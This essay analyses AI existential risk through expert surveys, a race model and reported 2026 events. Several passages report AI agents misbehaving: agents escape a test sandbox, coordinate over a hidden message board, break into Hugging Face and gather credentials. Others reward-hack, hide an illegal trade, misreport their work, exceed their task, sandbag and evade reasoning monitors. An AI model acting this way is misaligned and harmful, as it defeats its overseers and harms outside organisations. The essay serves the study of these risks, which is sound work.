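Suppose there is initially a 50 percent chance that today's methods will keep working on superhuman systems. If they will, current models have a 95 percent chance of behaving well. If they won't, and problems usually appear early, that chance might be only 20 percent. Observing good behaviour in current models should then raise the initial 50 percent to 83 percent. But if problems usually appear late, so that current models would have an 80 percent chance of behaving well even if the methods will later fail, the same observation raises it only to 54 percent.

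Dalrymple's change of mind is very large by this measure. Moving from 45 to 6.5 percent, the midpoints of his two ranges, would require evidence about 12 times as likely in worlds where humanity survives as in worlds where AI destroys it. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he had expected and is hopeful about using AI to supervise stronger AI.

Several people with detailed knowledge of today's models think problems could emerge later, as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger, who works with Leike at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but the essay in which he says so is titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Greenblatt expects many methods to fail once models far exceed human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are especially likely when systems go from less to more powerful than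 people, because they can then act in many more ways, including hiding what they do.

Leike argues that humans need only build an AI that they can trust and that is about as good as they are at alignment research. That AI can then work on aligning superintelligence. Humans should be able to check its work because it is in their own field.

A reader of *Alignment is not solved* replied that human science catches its errors because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent group to notice it. This resembles the weakness in Barak's monitoring, except that here the models can fail together without colluding.

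### Whether obedience makes misuse worse

Garriga-Alonso's evidence suggests that obedience can make misuse worse. In one experiment he discusses, a trading agent built on ChatGPT received an illegal tip while its managers were pressing it for results. It bought the shares and hid the reason. This behaviour fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when they encouraged it. He concludes that the agent was trying to do what its managers seemed to want. That makes AI takeover seem less of a worry, but it also suggests that such an agent would help managers who are criminals. This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's claim that many alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

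Developers can train a model to refuse harmful orders, and Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Barak supports the intention but thinks relying on a model's character to stop a power grab is "doomed to fail". A model working on a secret project has little information about the outside world, so it may be unable to detect that it is helping with a coup, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to the neighbours. Armies will also want systems that follow predictable rules, and will press developers for versions that refuse less often.

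He also doesn't want models to have the independence that resistance would require. A model free to leak secrets when it disapproves of a government would be making political decisions that he thinks belong to voters. Anyone who fears both dangers faces this dilemma, because a system that can defy a tyrant can also defy a legitimate government, and may do so by mistake.

Barak would rather give strong AI to those who oversee the powerful, including courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor could read far more documents than any human inspector, and showing it secrets would be safer because its owners could erase its memory afterwards. He also thinks monitoring deters misuse better than refusals alone. A North Korean intelligence officer loses nothing if an American model refuses to help, but might not dare to ask if the request could expose the whole operation.

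These remedies can conflict with measures against misalignment or terrorism. Restricting the best models to a few approved organisations makes it harder for terrorists to obtain them and leaves fewer developers who could make a fatal mistake, but it also gives those organisations the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. *All Watched Over* (2026), from the same blog as Barak's essay, suggests that concentration of power could be the "default path" even without such restrictions, because the most capable systems need ever larger data centres that few can afford.

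Pope thought a pause covering all the leading companies would probably spread power more widely, because others could catch up, while one covering only half of them would help the rest pull ahead. Barak expects that a pause on new models but not on sales could intensify commercial competition, as companies fought for customers before it ended. He was pleasantly surprised by *AI 2040*, because its plan for slowing down also calls for open research and broad access to AI.

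## Surveys that ask about technical failure and other causes separately

The optimists think misuse and racing are more dangerous than misalignment. A few surveys have asked larger groups how they divide the risk, but none asks directly about the technical failure and deployment steps.

### Bensinger's two questions

The closest attempt is *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), which reports the answers to two questions that Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The recipients included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres. Forty-four people replied between 3 and 26 May 2021, a response rate of about 38 percent.

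Both questions ask for the probability that the future turns out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. The first gives the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answers were 20 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Individual answers ranged from about 2 to 98 percent.

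In a note, Bensinger explained that the first question compares our future with that of a similar world that makes an enormous research effort. He suggested imagining ten thousand well-coordinated researchers who work on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrives. The first answer is therefore roughly the risk that research could remove, and the second is the whole risk from misalignment.

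The 10-point difference could come from developers ignoring a good solution, from part of the problem having no solution, or from both, so subtracting one answer from the other doesn't isolate the risk from developers. Some respondents did attribute the difference to developers. One, who answered 10 and 12 percent, said that the people who build AGI might not do what the research recommends. But a MIRI researcher who answered 26 and 66 percent also gave a purely technical reason, that alignment might be impossible, in addition to saying that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all and that alignment might put them at a competitive disadvantage.

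The first answer also reflects non-technical causes. One respondent counted cases in which some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care, or apply it wrongly. Another pointed out that a civilisation willing to spend so long on safety would also be willing to give up a lot of speed and profit, which would remove most of the risk.

One OpenAI researcher's answers depended heavily on how they interpreted the questions. The respondent answered 15 and 30 percent, assuming that the researchers would hand a blueprint to separate developers who might not follow it. If the respondent had assumed that the same careful researchers would build the system themselves, both answers would have been about 30 percent, with no change in the respondent's opinion of AI or of developers.

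The averages also overstate the typical gap. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher answer to the second question, 9 gave the same answer to both, and 5 gave a lower one. The median difference was 5 points, and five people with differences of 30 points or more account for about half of the average gap. One person who gave a lower second answer thought such a huge research effort might also prevent disasters like nuclear war, which the second question leaves out.

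Knowingly deploying a dangerous system also causes confusion, because it is unclear what reckless people intend. A MIRI respondent who answered 96 percent to the second question expected developers not to care about the danger. The respondent still counted the resulting deaths as unintended, because the developers wouldn't really have expected to die. Without such cases, the respondent would have answered about 85 percent.

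### Misalignment, war and misuse

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, divided the risk by type of catastrophe. In August 2020 they sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56 percent. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

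- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- AI leads to, or worsens, a catastrophic war between humans.
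- People deliberately misuse AI in some other way.
- Something else happens.

The median for each of the first five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "something else" was 20 percent. The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to the first three scenarios, which involve misalignment. Takeover has a similar share in Christiano's 2023 figures, at 22 of 46 points. The means for war and misuse were 15 to 18 percent each, so together they made up about a third of the risk.

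This even division describes the group much better than it describes individual respondents. Nearly two thirds of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three of the scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. If six equally large camps were each certain of a different scenario, the mean for every scenario would be about 17 percent, even though nobody believed the split was even. The actual answers were less extreme, but respondents weren't confident in them, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

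The survey separates misalignment from misuse but, like Christiano's tree, doesn't separate the two steps within misalignment. The war scenario may include racing, which also makes misalignment more likely.

The definition of an AI catastrophe is also so broad that someone afraid of reckless deployment and someone afraid of excessive caution could both report a high risk from AI. It covers any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, including a future that falls permanently short because people made poor use of AI. A reader objected that this combines the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. One of the researchers agreed that it did and thought this was reasonable, but said the instructions should have made it clear.

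### Who answers, and how the question is put

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent. These answers were much lower than those to Bensinger's second question, though they should have been higher, because Bensinger's question covers only misalignment and this one also includes misuse and war.

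The choice of respondents may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. About 19 percent of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 2 percent in the other survey. Without the MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer, the median answer to Bensinger's second question was still 26 percent.

MIRI's staff affected the size of the estimates much more than the gap between them. The five respondents who identified themselves as MIRI staff averaged 70 and 80 percent on the two questions, while everyone else averaged about 25 and 35 percent. The gap was 10 points in both groups, though that is a much smaller share of the MIRI group's estimates.

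The wording and format of the questions may also have affected the answers. Bensinger asked for a number, while the other survey offered a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10 percent and two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. A "drastically less" valuable future may sound more likely than an "existential catastrophe", which some people take to mean extinction even when the survey defines it more broadly.

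Both surveys asked people who work on AI risk, and who may have chosen that work because they think the danger is serious. Surveying AI researchers in general may not remove this bias. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that in earlier surveys of AI experts, people who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics". The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so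 the two groups don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

During the project, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years counted as an existential catastrophe, so an AI takeover in which civilisation survived would not.

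Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these by how much each answer would change a person's forecast, taking into account how likely the person thought that answer was. The table gives some of the highest-ranked cruxes for each group. Its figures are group medians, so they can hide larger changes in individual forecasts. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

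| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied it closely accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
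| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause human extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

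A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's risk estimate to 2 percent, compared with about 24 percent without one. The group therefore seems to expect that developers would mostly use a solution if they had one. The gap may slightly overstate the effect of the solution itself, because a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether it counted, and a world that had found one by 2030 might also be more competent in other ways.

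The solution would not change the sceptics' median. They mainly doubt whether AI systems will seek power and whether any system could kill everyone, so deadlier technology or evidence of power-seeking would worry them more. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises likewise doubted disempowerment much more than they doubted that alignment is hard.

The concerned group could be interested in alignment without trusting developers, because a crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Suppose someone sees a 30 percent chance that alignment stays unsolved and, if it does, a 90 percent chance that somebody deploys a system that causes a catastrophe. The risk is then 27 percent. Learning whether alignment will be solved would change this estimate by an average of 38 percentage points, since it would either fall to zero or rise to 90 percent. Learning whether people would deploy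 a catastrophic unaligned system would change it by only about 5 points, because this person already expects them to. Deployment is therefore a weak crux here, though preventing it would remove the whole risk.

The concerned group's other answers fit this explanation. They put the risk at 9 percent with an enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months, and at about 22 percent without one. They gave such a pause only a 5 percent chance, so it ranked low as a crux. One sceptic summed up the group's case as "Even if humans could deploy AGI safely, they won't".

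Changes in people's conduct also affected the concerned group's estimates during the project. Six of the 11 lowered their forecasts, and three of those cited the response of policymakers or the public to AI. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a coordinated slowdown now seemed more likely. Even the top-ranked crux in the table is not purely technical, because the five researchers it names (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) could halve their estimates because governments had become more careful.

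None of the cruxes would settle much of the disagreement. Learning what METR found, one of the best cruxes, would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute gives several deeper reasons for the gap, including disagreements about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals and how well society will respond. Each side could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause.

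The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or lead to very low well-being. The concerned group put the chance at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. These estimates include harm from misuse. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing and which outcomes count.

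### A survey from late 2025

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask experts separately how likely alignment is to remain unsolved and how likely people are to deploy a misaligned system anyway. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round study of 272 international experts from late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own.

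They rated 24 risks over the next five years. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). They put the chance from competitive dynamics, which covers racing by companies and states, at 16.6 percent (12.0 to 21.6). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates.

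The two categories overlap, although they look like the technical step and the deployment step. The dangerous capabilities category doesn't measure technical failure, because those capabilities can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Racing causes harm mostly by leading people to release unsafe systems. If a company rushed out a misaligned system that then designed a deadly virus, both categories could apply. Adding or combining the experts' figures would also be misleading. They gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks, and if those 18 were independent, the chance that one or more of them caused a catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 percent.

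The threshold for a catastrophe is also far lower than in the other surveys. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count, and that financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and imagined different ways it could happen.

The study suggests that the experts expect practical safety measures to reduce the danger from racing. When they assumed that people would adopt such measures, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 10 percent or less, a drop of about two fifths or more. Estimates stayed above 10 percent for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

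## Why developers deploy systems they know to be risky, and what they have done

The estimates above rely on guesses about how AI developers will behave. Models of technology races explain why a developer might knowingly accept a large risk, and several decisions AI companies made in 2026 give some evidence of how they respond to danger in practice.

### A race in which carelessness buys speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at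 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, losing to that rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, an enmity of 1, and knowledge of each other's capability. If both take every precaution, they score 0.4 and 0, and the stronger team wins safely. The weaker team gains nothing from that, so it would rather cut its safety to 0.5, which raises its score to 0.5 and lets it win with a 50 percent chance of disaster. To be sure of staying ahead, the stronger team has to cut its own safety to 0.4, which is the size of its lead. That raises its score to 1.0, the most the weaker team can reach with no precautions at all. The stronger team still wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

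With an enmity of 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent risk of disaster. The weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.4 to win, and a less than 40 percent chance of success is worth no more to it than letting its rival win.

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. The table gives the risk of disaster when the maximum is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

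| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows who is ahead, a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, the risk is then 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

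In this model, the danger is also always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

In the model, complete safety is always available and the winner knows exactly how much risk it has chosen, so every disaster follows from a team knowingly deploying a risky system. Unsolved alignment can be added by assuming that even full precautions work only 80 percent of the time. This reduces every team's chance of success by the same proportion, so the teams choose the same safety levels as before. With an enmity of 1 and no information, the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 20 percent for two teams and from 60 to 68 percent for five.

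Later work casts doubt on the result about knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because the teams in the older model cannot respond to one another over time. When firms can respond, knowing a rival's position also lets them check that it is holding back. *AI 2040* relies on openness for much the same reason.

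Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A game can't show how executives would behave with lives at stake, but this one suggests that competition can lead people to take risks even when they don't underestimate them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

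### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. They had used a shared store of software packages as a message board and as a route to the internet. When they got stuck, they looked for solutions on other companies' systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

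Some agents refused to take part. Another recognised that the attack was outside its task and stopped, but resumed after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board.

Here OpenAI mainly misjudged the danger. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed one route and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. The company then resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. On Halpern's measure, OpenAI therefore deserves more blame if we judge it by what it should have known than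 by what those leaders believed.

Both kinds of risk contributed. On the technical side, training had rewarded some of the behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could also make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. OpenAI ran these checks itself afterwards, knowing what to look for, so the results may be too favourable. Still, they fit Shlegeris's view that much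 of the danger comes from companies not using methods they already have.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The agents gathered passwords and administrator access, but mainly to get a better score, and nobody has shown that they could have taken over anything larger than computer networks. The incident is therefore evidence of how a developer responds to a limited failure, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone would use a system they knew could seize power.

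### Pauses and a shelved model

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

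A second pause followed in September. A research model in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a network flaw to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A rule OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause the activity after a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was false. If this was such an alert, they stopped the run about two hours late. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the suspension lasted 11 days.

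In both cases OpenAI knew of a danger and slowed down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is more restraint than the race model predicts for a company with close competitors. But OpenAI also had good self-interested reasons to stop, because in July the agents had broken into its own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

The pauses were also short, about 25 days in total, and they interrupted research, not sales of existing products. Even Greenblatt's Plan C would take two to nine months. The pauses showed that OpenAI thought the danger justified at least 25 days of delay, but not that it would wait two years with a rival three months behind.

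OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is better evidence of restraint, because the problem was misalignment itself. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a "trade-off". The model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but the same persistence could lead it to do things that nobody had approved.

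This was a known danger, and OpenAI showed the kind of restraint Carlsmith expects when tests reveal a problem. But it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement while keeping its place in the market. Also, the tests revealed the problem because the model misbehaved where people could see it.

### Releasing a model above the Critical level

On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in its safety rules. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was above that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, less than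 a month after its first warning.

OpenAI restricted what the public could do with Astra. The released version refuses to write working demonstrations of attacks, and businesses can't use it until an administrator switches it on, according to The Next Web (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI judged that these and other safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone making ten independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's own refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on separate systems that detect misuse.

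Misuse was a known danger, since OpenAI knew what the model could do and released it with restrictions. Misalignment is harder to classify, because the Critical level measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. In a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

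Other evidence is less reassuring. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports rates of 29.2 percent for Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, and 6.3 percent for Sol.

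The institute and OpenAI tested different situations, so both results may be accurate. If the institute's test is a better guide to real use, OpenAI misjudged the model. If Astra behaved well only because it recognised OpenAI's tests, those tests missed the danger. In either case, OpenAI knew of some of the risk, because it knew its methods might miss such deception.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra despite evidence that some of the company's checks were getting weaker. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

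This comes closer to knowingly deploying a misaligned system. The model had real faults but was very useful, like the agent described earlier that does 99 tasks well and misbehaves on the hundredth. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Nobody has shown that either model could take over, so releasing them was a much smaller risk than the one in Carlsmith's estimate. But incomplete reporting was also one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so a fault of this general kind doesn't always prevent a release.

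### Harm before release

Most of the estimates assume that the danger begins when somebody deploys a system. In 2026, several harms came from training and testing instead. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations, as early as April, during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. That looks like an undetected danger, at least when the tests began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

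The most serious version of this, Carlsmith's "unintentional deployment", doesn't fit easily into his premises. Leaving it out can make restraint look more effective than it is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a misaligned system escapes during testing and causes a disaster and, if it doesn't escape, a 20 percent chance that its developer releases it and causes the same disaster. The total risk is 28 percent, and the 10 percent risk from testing would remain even if the developer never released a misaligned system.

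Testing can be riskier than ordinary use because developers want to see what a model can do. OpenAI deliberately ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. This somewhat supports MIRI's view that building a dangerous system and deploying it are almost the same step. But OpenAI regained control, and a better-isolated test can reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it.

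Isolation is difficult to get right. When OpenAI used teams of agents to test its defences before resuming training on October 1, the agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. The company says it fixed the flaws and found no easy route that agents could use without its monitors detecting them. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

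In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers training and internal use as well as release. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI no longer connects its training environments for frontier models to the live internet and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Halting output faster would have made little difference in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do.

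### Pledges to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If Anthropic ever went ahead under the new policy because a rival was close, knowing that its safeguards were inadequate, it would be accepting a known danger, though the policy change itself is not a deployment.

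The change fits the race model, in which the leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows. Defenders of such a policy often argue that if a careful company stops, a careless one will win the race. The earlier example, with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0 and an enmity of 1, shows when this argument holds. If the stronger team pledges complete safety, the weaker one can win with a safety level just under 0.6. The risk of disaster is then about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent when both teams race, so the pledge makes the world safer even though the team that keeps it loses. But if the weaker team's precautions are only half as effective, its victory brings a 70 percent risk, and the pledge makes things worse. The argument therefore depends on how much worse the rival is at safety, as well as on whether it would carry on.

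A company can avoid this dilemma if its rivals slow down too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI lists his three steps as outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first such assessments, by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

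Outside evaluators may find dangers that a company has missed or misjudged. They could also help rivals trust one another if they report on each company's precautions as well as its abilities. But when an evaluator finds a problem, somebody still needs the power to stop the work.

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press describes as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could make a company more careful, but they don't reduce the advantage of finishing first, so a company that followed the accord fully could still lose its market to a faster rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which applies its race model to the accord, treats the contest to finish first as a separate reason for racing, alongside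 impatience and the harm that falls on others.
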